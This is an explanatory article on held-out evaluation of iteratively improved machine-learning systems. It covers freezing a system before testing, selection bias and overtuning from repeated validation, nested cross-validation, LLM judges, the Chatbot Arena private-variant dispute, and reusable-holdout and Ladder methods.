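# Held-out testing when a model is improved step by step: freezing the system before the test and checking for overfitting to the evaluator

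## Training, validation and test data, and what a frozen system is

Held-out testing means measuring a system on data that was not used to build it. This is easy when someone builds a system once and then tests it, but harder when people improve it in rounds, as they now do with most machine learning systems. They try a version, look at its score, change something and try again. After a few rounds, the system depends partly on the data behind those scores and partly on whoever or whatever did the scoring. The *controller* is the part of a system that makes its decisions and that people are trying to improve. It may be a neural network, a prompt (the written instructions a language model receives) or an ordinary program.

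Practitioners divide their data into three sets by what each set may influence. Training data may influence everything about the system, since developers use it to fit the system. Validation data may influence which version developers choose and what they adjust from one version to the next. Test data may influence only the number that developers report at the end, not the system itself.

Suppose a company has a support assistant, a language model that answers customers under a prompt (the figures are invented). The developers first fine-tune the model, adjusting its internal weights, on training data made up of 5,000 past conversations in which staff solved the customer's problem. They then split 400 other conversations at random into two sets of 200 and use the first set for validation. They run the assistant on it, mark each reply pass or fail, and find that 61% pass. When they read the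 failures, they notice that the assistant keeps promising refunds the company doesn't give, so they add a sentence to the prompt, and the next version scores 66%. They make ten revisions in this way, with mixed results, and keep the eighth, which scores highest at 76%.

They open the second pile only now, and run the chosen version on it once. Of the 200 replies, 140 pass, so they should report 70%. The 76% came from conversations the developers had been studying all along. It was also the best of eleven scores, and picking the best of several scores tends by itself to give a figure that is too high.

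Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, wrote this loop down as a function. In words, it reads:

next version = U(current version, validation data, training data, g(current version, test data), outside circumstances)

U stands for the developer, and g for whatever feedback from the test data reaches the developer. In the support example g is empty for all ten revisions, and that is what makes the second pile a test set. The label on the file has nothing to do with it. If the 70% disappoints the developers and they write an eleventh revision because of it, g is no longer empty and the second pile has become validation data. (Machine learning writers also quite often swap the words "validation" and "test", so it pays to check what a paper did with each set.)

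Testing on separate data is older than electronic computing. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traced it to Larson, who in 1931 split an educational sample at random to see how much a regression's fit shrank on the other part, and to Horst, who in 1941 found a similar drop when predicting success in marriage. Pattern recognition researchers adopted the practice around 1960. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a thesis on handwritten characters and mailed his dataset to other researchers. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) describes using one sample of patterns to design the machine and a different one to test it, and examines how good the resulting error estimate is. Two sets are enough as long as nobody uses the second to choose between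 versions. Stone's method, which he called "two-deep" analysis, leaves out one case to assess the choice, then leaves out each remaining case in turn to make the choice. Separate validation and test sets serve the same two purposes with fixed sets of data, and neural-network textbooks of the 1990s gave the training, validation and test sets their present roles.

### What counts as an adaptation step

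An *adaptation step* is any change to the system that a person or a program makes in response to a score. In fine-tuning, for example, an algorithm repeatedly computes the model's error on training examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The ten prompt edits are adaptation steps too, even though they don't change the weights. This is easy to miss because editing a prompt feels like writing rather than fitting. The rule in a University of Cambridge course handbook is broad enough to cover such edits. It calls for a development set (another name for validation data) wherever the experimenter might alter the experimental conditions after the first test, whether or not any software is tuning parameters.

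Smaller choices are adaptation steps too. For example, suppose the assistant hands a conversation to a human whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, and the developers try 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and keep 0.6 because it scored best. Choosing a hyperparameter is also an adaptation step. A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that training does not change and that developers pick by training several times with different values and comparing the results.

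Early stopping and checkpoint choice make the final weights depend on the validation data in a less obvious way. In early stopping, the developers watch the validation error during training, stop when it starts to rise, and go back to the weights from before the rise. In checkpoint choice, they save a copy of the weights at intervals and keep the copy with the best validation score. Both procedures use the validation data to choose which weights to keep, even though no validation conversation is used in a weight update.

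Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gave a similar list of ways a held-out set leaks into a system: hyperparameter tuning, feature selection, checking a stopping condition, and decisions by an analyst who looks at results along the way. These leaks concerned them because a held-out score is a valid estimate of true accuracy when the system is independent of the held-out data, and each leak can break that independence.

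All of this is a legitimate part of development when it is done on validation data. It becomes a problem when developers use the test data in the same way, and freezing the system guards against this. A system is *frozen* when every part that could be changed in response to test results stays fixed from before anyone sees the first test score until the result is reported. For the assistant, this includes at least the weights, the prompt and the hand-over threshold. The developers can keep improving the assistant afterwards, but they will need new test conversations for the next version.

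A team can rely on its own discipline to keep its system frozen, or an outside body can hold the test data. The US standards institute NIST took the second approach in 2026, when it launched an evaluation program that keeps models from being exposed to the test data in advance. The program begins with large vision language models, which take images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

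### The judge, and two questions for a final test

A customer's complaint has many good answers, so replies to it can't be graded with an answer key like a multiple-choice exam. Someone must read each reply and decide whether it passes. Testing eleven versions on 200 conversations produces 2,200 replies, and at three minutes each, reading them takes 110 hours before the final test begins.

This is the main reason people use a *judge*, a language model that scores another system's outputs or decisions, often against a written list of criteria. A judge can grade the 2,200 replies quickly and cheaply, so the developers can get a score after every edit. Published evaluations can be even larger. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, runs nine models three times on each of 1,000 tasks. This produces 27,000 task scores, each based on pass/fail verdicts on separate criteria.

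A second reason matters more for frontier models. As models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers are running out of ways to test new ones, and they hope that models can evaluate each other. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes this hope but is skeptical of it. Model judges are biased in their own favor. Statisticians can correct a judge with a small number of human labels, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

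When a judge's feedback is used to improve a system, the final test must check separately whether the gain holds on new data and whether it holds under a measure the system was not tuned to.

We can answer the first question from the 200 unseen conversations, up to sampling error, but not the second if the same judge marks them. Suppose the judge gives extra credit to long, apologetic replies. Revisions that made replies longer and more apologetic will then have scored well and been kept, and the assistant will get the same extra credit on the unseen conversations. The 70% would be a good estimate of how often this judge passes the assistant, but it might be a poor estimate of how often customers get help. Testing on more conversations would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't correct for the judge's bias.

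Answering the second question requires an *independent measure*, which is a measure of success that played no part in the adaptation. It can be a real outcome, ratings by people who don't know which version wrote which reply, or a judge that nobody used during development. For the assistant, a natural outcome to measure is whether the customer writes again about the same problem within a week. Measuring this would require a live trial, because the customers in the old transcripts never saw the new replies. Blind ratings of the 200 test replies are easier to get and would take about ten hours of reading.

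Stone had already separated the two measures in 1974, in a setting without judges. He saw "no very good reason" why the loss function (the rule that puts a number on an error) used to choose a predictor should also be used to assess it, though he thought the one used for assessment should stay fixed. In his simulations, choosing with the assessment loss function did not always give the best predictor. So tuning to a cheap judge is not wrong in principle, and it may even be the best way to get a good assistant. But the final assessment should use the measure that people care about, chosen beforehand.

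### How far a pass rate moves by chance

If the random split had put a different 200 conversations in the test pile, the result could just as easily have been 67% or 72% as 70%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which extends beyond them. The company wants to know the generalized accuracy because its next customers won't be the ones in the transcripts.

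If a share p of n independent test cases pass, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the population value, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 70% accuracy on 400 cases, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/400) = 0.023, or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 65.5% to 74.5%. The support assistant has only 200 test conversations, so its standard error is 3.2 points and its interval runs from about 64% to 76%. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many cases. Reducing it to one point at 70% accuracy would take 2,100 cases. Hubis and colleagues report that "How large does my test set need to be?" was among the questions their users asked most. This formula gives a first answer for a test set that developers use once.

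A claim of improvement compares two pass rates, so it is less certain than either one. Say the developers also run the original prompt on the 200 test conversations, changing nothing in response, and it passes 62%. The gain is 8 points. If they treat the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, here 4.7 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1 to +17, so the revisions might have had no effect. But both versions faced the same conversations, and some conversations are hard for any version. Miller therefore recommends comparing the two versions case by case, which requires no extra replies. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 3.3 points and the interval becomes roughly +1.5 to +14.5, which excludes zero.

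The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and often they aren't. If the 200 conversations came from 50 customers, four from each, and each customer's conversations always passed or failed together, there would in effect be only 50 observations, and the standard error would double to 6.5 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, observes that evaluators have largely continued to report scores without error bars.

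Some of the noise comes from the model and the judge rather than the choice of questions. A language model may answer the same message differently on a second run, and a judge may mark the same answer differently. *L2-Bench* divides the standard error into two parts, one for variation between tasks and one for variation in responses and verdicts on the same task. Repeated runs shrink only the second. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and further answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in total. Repeated runs don't remove a judge's consistent preference for apologies, because it affects every run, and the standard error doesn't include it.

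The formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the 76% that the eighth revision scored on the validation pile. That figure would be right if the developers had picked this version without looking at those conversations, but they picked it because its score on them was the highest of eleven.

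## Why the score that selected a version overstates it

A version's validation score is its true quality plus an error that depends on which cases happened to be in the validation set. This error averages zero if developers pick a version without looking at its score. But when they score several versions and keep the highest scorer, they favor versions that were lucky as well as versions that are good, so the winner's error is positive on average. *Selection bias* is the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true quality.

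The effect is clearest when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a team has 50 versions of a controller, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each one on 400 cases. The standard error is 2.3 points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) averages about 2.25. The expected best score is therefore

70% + 2.25 × 2.3 points ≈ 75%

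The team seems to have gained five points, but on new cases the winner would average 70%, like the other 49. With only 100 validation cases, the standard error is 4.6 points and the expected best score is about 80%. The same calculation gives the expected excess, in points, for other numbers of versions and cases:

| Equally good versions | 100 cases | 400 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
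| 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

So far the errors have been independent, as if each version had its own 400 cases. Normally every version faces the same cases, and two prompts that differ by one sentence pass and fail mostly the same ones. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, we can split each error into a shared part and a private part:

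error of version i = σ(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ)

Here σ is the standard error, and Z and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normal draws. The shared part raises or lowers all 50 scores equally, so it doesn't affect which version scores highest. Only the private part does, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). The expected excess is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it from 5.2 points to 3.6 when ρ is 0.5 and to 1.6 when ρ is 0.9.

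The excess also shrinks when the versions really differ in accuracy. If the 50 true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are again independent, the expected best score is 76.8% and the selected version's true accuracy averages 73.0%. Choosing by score therefore raises true accuracy by an average of 3.0 points over the 70% mean, less than half of the 6.8-point gain in the score.

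The support assistant's 76% was the best of eleven scores on 200 conversations. If the eleven versions had been equally good, the best score would have exceeded their true score by about 5 points on average with independent errors, or 3.6 points with a correlation of 0.5. So selection bias and the test set's sampling error could easily account for the drop to 70%. The developers couldn't have replaced the test with a standard correction, because the right correction depends on how correlated the errors are and how much the versions really differ, and they know neither.

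The calculation is the same whether the versions differ in weights, hyperparameters, prompts or only the random seed used in training. The best score can overstate performance even when the model isn't flexible enough to memorize anything and nobody cheats, since here the team ran every version once and truthfully reported the best result.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed the effect on pure noise. They generated datasets of 40 samples, each sample with 6,000 random numbers standing in for gene measurements, and divided the samples into two classes with no real difference between them, so no classifier could beat a 50% error rate. They then tuned two hyperparameters of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and kept the values with the lowest estimated error. That estimate was below 30% on 38% of the datasets,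 but the tuned classifiers did no better than chance on independent data.

The same problem arises when language models tune agents. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had frontier models improve an agent's harness (the code and prompts around a fixed language model), then scored each final version on hidden test cases. In 115 of 162 runs, the test score was lower than the best validation score from the search. If the best validation score were an unbiased estimate and the two sets were equally hard, we would expect this in about half the runs. The validation sets had only 36 to 98 cases, so luck could have affected the scores a lot. But Ursekar and colleagues caution that a mismatch between the validation and test sets could also explain the result.

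### When tuning makes the system worse

Selection bias alone only makes the reported score wrong, but tuning on a noisy score can also make the system worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases from a known source, which let them compute each classifier's true error. On each dataset they adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the estimated error. The estimate fell throughout, but the true error, on average, fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the later steps fitted chance features of the 64 cases. Training a model for too long produces a very similar curve.

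They also compared a simple and a flexible form of the same classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple form has one setting that controls how it measures similarity between cases, while the flexible form has a separate setting for each input feature. The flexible form can always copy the simple one, so it would never do worse if the score used for tuning were perfect. But it had significantly lower test error on only one dataset, and the simple form did better on most. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible form had a better tuning score, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple form.

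Tuning more settings gives a search more ways to fit noise, but tuning only two can still bias the score. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tuned the simple form, which has two settings, once on all the data and then estimated its error on parts of the same data, a shortcut they had seen in published work. The shortcut gave a lower error than redoing the tuning for each part on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.2 points. This gap is often as large as the difference between competing methods. A second common shortcut understated the error of some methods more than others, so a biased procedure can change how methods rank as well as inflate their scores.

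A score that is wrong by the same amount for every version still identifies the best one. Cawley and Talbot therefore argue that for choosing between versions, low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) builds this distinction into its definition of *overtuning*, which is the test error of the version currently selected by validation score, minus the lowest test error of any version selected so far. Suppose a search first selects a version with 20% test error, then one with 15%, then one with 17%. The overtuning is 2 points. The search had lowered test error by 5 points before raising it by 2, so the relative overtuning is 2/5, or 0.4. A relative overtuning above 1 means that the final version has a higher test error than the first one selected.

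To find out how often this happens, Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven large studies that had published both validation and test results for every configuration tried. They set aside the 38.5% of searches that barely improved test performance at any point, because the ratio is unstable for those searches. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning. About 30% lost more than a tenth of their gain, and 10% ended up worse than the first or default configuration. One study had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their searches. These frequencies come from conventional machine learning models, mostly on tabular data, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when people tune prompts or agents.

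One of the seven studies systematically varied the conditions over 14,400 searches. Going from 500 cases to 5,000 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. The choice of model mattered more. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were about five times those for a simple linear model. Longer searches led to more overtuning, but the effect leveled off.

### Nested cross-validation

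Overtuning is most likely with small datasets, where it is also hardest to set aside data for a separate test. Analysts with little data often use *cross-validation* instead. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, score on the remaining one, and repeat until each fold has been used for scoring once. The average of the five scores is a reasonable estimate of performance for a single configuration fixed in advance. But if they compute this average for 20 configurations and report the best, selection biases the reported average upward.

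*Nested cross-validation* solves this by treating the tuning as part of the training. With 100 cases and 20 configurations, it goes as follows:

1. Divide the cases at random into five folds of 20 and set the first fold aside.
2. Run the whole tuning procedure on the other 80 cases. Score all 20 configurations by ordinary five-fold cross-validation, pick the best, and train a model with it on all 80.
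3. Score that model on the 20 cases set aside.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside, starting the tuning from scratch each time.
5. Average the five scores from the folds set aside. This is the estimate to report.
6. Run the tuning procedure once more on all 100 cases to get the model for actual use.

This takes 606 training runs, compared with 101 for the tuning alone, but no fold influences the model it is used to score. The procedure removed nearly all of the bias on Varma and Simon's noise datasets. It is essentially the "two-deep" analysis that Stone proposed in 1974.

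The five rounds may well pick five different configurations, and none of the five models is the one from step 6. The average estimates how well this tuning procedure does on datasets of roughly this size from this source. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, call it a "P-estimate" for this reason, where P is the protocol that chose the model. They also found that the result changes with the random division into folds, so they repeat the whole cross-validation 50 times and report the range as well as the mean.

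In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that for standard linear regression, ordinary cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. They add that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow, because each case is used for both training and testing, which makes the folds' scores correlated.

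Nested cross-validation therefore measures something slightly different from the performance of the frozen system. It is also hard to do when people make the changes. The support assistant's developers would have to write their ten prompt revisions five times, each time forgetting the conversations they had set aside. An automated optimizer can start again with no memory, but the average score would still describe the optimizer rather than the prompt the company is about to release to customers. To measure that prompt, the developers need cases that were not used to choose it.

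### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

In 2025, selection bias became the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a closely watched ranking of language models. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the separate vision leaderboard. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

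They also tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. It is less clear how much a provider can gain from submitting many variants, because the paper's simulation results conflict. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

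The site's operators rejected the 100-point figure in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. In their own simulation, which used real Arena data, the best of 50 identical submissions gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. That is plausible. If all opponents are equally strong and there are no ties, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points on the Arena scale, and the best of 50 identical submissions should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. A technical note from the operators, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the disputed simulation mixes noise with real differences in quality between variants of a model. Helping a provider find its best variant "is part of a benchmark's job", so only the part of the gain that comes from noise is bias.

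The operators are right about this, and the large figures should not be read as pure bias. LMArena also objected that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores differ by no more than ordinary noise. That's true, but it is a weaker objection because selection bias comes from ordinary noise. The intervals extend about 20 points either way, so the standard error is about 10 points. With that number of votes, a provider who always published the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average, and one who published the best of 27 would gain about 20.

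The operators' best argument is that voting continues after a model's release. The new votes in effect test a version that is already fixed, so they carry no selection bias. But the old votes still count if they stay in the average. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to under 3 points after 9,000 new votes.

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every variant's score and to cap private variants, for example at three per provider at a time. The site adopted neither proposal. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, providers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. But if a model was tested anonymously before release, its score now counts as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This deals with the noise, but a provider with 27 variants still has more chances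 to find one that voters like than a provider with one.

### When a large validation set is enough

Selection bias shrinks as the validation set grows, so a large enough validation set sometimes makes a separate test set unnecessary. For 50 equally good versions with 70% accuracy and independent errors, the highest validation score exceeds the true accuracy by about 103/√n points on average, where n is the number of validation cases. Reducing this excess to one point takes about 10,600 cases, and reducing it to half a point takes about 42,500. The number of versions matters much less. With 1,000 versions instead of 50, reducing the excess to one point takes about 22,000 cases.

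These are averages, and a cautious developer may want a guarantee. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound that covers the worst case. If N candidates are fixed before anyone sees the validation data, then with probability 1 − δ every one of their scores lies within

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

of the true value. For 50 candidates and 95% confidence, this is 9.7 points with 400 cases and 0.9 points with 50,000. Some of the validation sets that Bertran and colleagues used are that large, including one of 50,000 census records. Someone who tunes a classifier on such data and claims a five-point improvement doesn't need a separate test set to rule out selection bias.

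Reducing selection bias by enlarging the validation set is usually too expensive with language-model agents, because every version has to run on every validation case. Testing fifty versions on 10,600 cases takes 530,000 runs. Testing fifty versions on 400 cases, then one frozen version on 2,100 test cases, takes 22,100 runs, and the final score has a standard error of one point and no selection bias. Using the larger validation set would identify the best version more reliably, but it is an expensive way to get an accurate score.

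Both calculations also assume that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the validation data. The support assistant's developers broke this assumption with their first revision, when they read the failed conversations and wrote a sentence about refunds in response. When earlier results shape the next version, which is called adaptive reuse, N has to count every version the developers might have written if the results had been different, not just the eleven they tried.

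## How repeated looks use up a test set, and why benchmarks have survived them

For k versions fixed in advance and scored on n cases, the worst-case error bound √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) grows very slowly with k. With 400 cases and 95% confidence, going from 50 versions to 5,000 raises it only from 9.7 points to 12.4. A test set can become unreliable much faster under *adaptive reuse*, when earlier scores shape the next version, because the bound's proof assumes that the versions don't depend on the test scores.

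The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, under which a single version's score differs from the true value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With k versions, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2ke^(−2nε²). Setting this upper limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

Hoeffding's inequality requires that the version being tested not depend on the test cases. In a development loop, the second version does depend on them, through the first version's score. A pass rate on n cases can take n + 1 values, and the developers might have built a different second version for each. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count the possibilities this way and get up to (n + 1)^(k−1) versions by round k, all of which the bound has to cover. For the support assistant's eleven versions on 200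 validation conversations, the bound is 12 points if the developers fixed the list in advance and 38 points if each version could depend on all the earlier scores. The 38 points are an upper limit on the error in the scores, and the actual error could be smaller. But this limit accounts only for what the developers learned from the scores, not for what they learned by reading the failed conversations.

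### A majority vote of random guessers

An artificial example shows how much damage adaptive reuse can do. Take 1,000 test cases whose labels are coin flips, so that no method can be right more than half the time on new cases. Someone who can learn the score of anything they submit then does the following:

1. They submit 101 guessers, each of which answers every case at random. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points.
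2. They reverse every guesser that scored below 50%, so a guesser with 49% becomes one with 51%. The average score is now 51.3%.
3. They combine all 101 guessers by majority vote.

On average, 51.8 of the 101 votes on a test case are right, with a standard deviation of 5. The combined guesser, which takes the majority vote, therefore scores about 60% on the reused test set. It scores 50% on new cases, because the reversals carry no information about them.

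The vote's score is 10 points too high, which exceeds the 6.4-point bound for 101 fixed versions. That bound holds for the 101 original guessers, but the vote is a new version that depends on 101 answers, each either "above half" or "below half". The procedure could have produced any of 2^101 votes. Replacing k with that number gives a bound of 19 points, which covers the result.

The excess grows roughly as √(k/n). With 401 guessers, the vote would score about 69%, while the bound for fixed versions would rise only to 7.0 points. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a close variant that discards guessers scoring below half instead of reversing them. They point out that the competition site Kaggle could not stop this attack by rounding scores to five decimals, because it works even when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for their 4,000 labels.

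An analyst acting in good faith can do something similar. Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, which had helped select the attributes, and 50% on fresh data.

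### Limiting what the test set gives away

The simplest remedy is to collect a new test set for every version, but this requires many cases. Measuring ten versions to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 cases per version, or 12,000 in all, according to a formula from Hubis and colleagues. The alternatives are to keep one test set and restrict what developers learn from it.

Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can do anything with the training data. For each version submitted, the algorithm works as follows:

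1. Compute the version's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, return the training score. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The analyst already has the training score, so step 2 reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. Step 3 reveals more, so each use is deducted from the budget. In the simulation with random attributes, this procedure kept the classifier from overfitting to the held-out set, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. In theory, the number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided the number of budget deductions grows more slowly than the square of the number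 of held-out cases.

The theory is much less useful at ordinary test-set sizes. Suppose a team wants 100 answers, each within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. The formula in the proof requires about 14 million held-out cases, while a new test set for each of the 100 versions would take only about 41,500 cases in total. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation than their proof requires. Those settings worked in the simulation, but the proof's guarantee doesn't cover them.

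Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and was designed for competitions. It stores the best score so far and publishes a new score, rounded, only if it beats that one by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Most random submissions therefore get the same reply, which makes the majority vote useless. The Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3), whereas the error from publishing every score can grow like √(k/n).

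The Ladder achieves this guarantee by tracking only the best score so far instead of accurately scoring every version. This also means it isn't bound by a proof that no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen versions, where n is the number of test cases. But its error falls slowly as the test set grows, roughly as 1/n^(1/3), so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 by adding randomness. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

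Choosing the margin in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the current best one, case by case, and uses one standard error of the difference as the margin. For the support assistant this would be about 3 points. A revision that improved accuracy from 61% to 66% would get a new score, but a further improvement to 67% would still be reported as 66%. When Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle photo-quality competition this way, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the rankings hardly changed. The restriction therefore did little harm there, though there had been little overfitting for it to prevent.

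*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) goes further and proposes a test that returns only pass or fail. It is meant for scientists who try many hypotheses and stop once a few have passed. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the scientists could have produced the same list of hypotheses without the data by assuming that each one had failed. The list is therefore fixed again, and the test can reject exponentially many false hypotheses.

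Bertran and colleagues combine the two ideas in a *one-bit ladder*. After each submission, the developer learns only whether it beat the best version so far. The number of possible histories is then small enough to count. If the developer may make T submissions, and the first always counts as an improvement, the jth improvement can arise from at most

N = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

different histories, because only the positions of the other j − 1 improvements are open. Each history leads to one version, so N takes the place of k in the bound:

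√(ln(2N/δⱼ)/(2n))

where the δⱼ are shares of the total allowed error probability δ. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation cases, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh, where N is about 14 million. The developer has to set both limits before starting. With the support assistant's 200 conversations, the same calculation gives 23 points at the seventh improvement, so this guarantee too is of little use for small validation sets.

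### Old benchmarks on new data

The strongest objection to these precautions is that machine learning has largely done without them and its results have held up. Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same few benchmarks for many years, seeing full scores and with no limit on the number of tests. If repeated testing typically caused as much overfitting as it does in the worst case, much of the reported progress would have been an illusion.

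Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for two of the most heavily used benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet of larger photographs in a thousand. They drew new images from the original sources, restricted ImageNet photographs to a similar period of upload, and repeated the original labeling procedure. This gave them 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran classifiers from about a decade of research on both the old and the new sets. Every classifier did worse on the new images, as these four examples show:

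| Classifier | Original set | New set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (pre-deep-learning method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The drops are too large to be sampling error, since the new scores are accurate to within about a point. The better models dropped less. On average, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models' ranking barely changed. If overfitting to the old test images had caused the drops, the newest models should have dropped most, because researchers had the longest time to tune them to those images.

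Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool. The inference depends on any overfitting being greater in later models. If every model had overfitted by the same amount, all their accuracies would have dropped equally and the slope would not have revealed it. The experiment can't show how much of any single model's drop came from overfitting and how much from harder images.

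Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle splits the same hidden test data into a public and a private part, so a gap between the two scores is less likely to come from one part having harder images. Competitors see their public scores on a leaderboard throughout the competition, and the private scores decide the final ranking. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than a hundred competitions and, as Bertran and colleagues summarize it, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. According to Schneider and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues attributed poor generalization more to differences between the data distributions than to overuse of the test set. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that public and private scores generally move together over a competition, though with considerable variance.

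One exception is a competition to detect Higgs boson events, with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team's results show a sharp peak on the public data and none at the same place on the private data. An automated optimizer with access to a score adjusts a system in much the same way, but faster.

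### Why the damage has been small

One explanation for why benchmarks have survived repeated use is that the versions people test are very similar. Mania and colleagues checked how often pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong on the same image. The average was 85%, against 62% if their errors had been independent. For equally accurate classifiers, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which would cut the selection bias among fixed versions by more than a third.

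The ImageNet test set is also large, with 50,000 images. The standard calculation already allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance before there is a 5% chance that any score is off by more than a percentage point. Taking the models' similarity into account roughly quadruples that number. But the guarantee for adaptive reuse improves only if the models researchers might have tried are also similar, and nobody can observe those.

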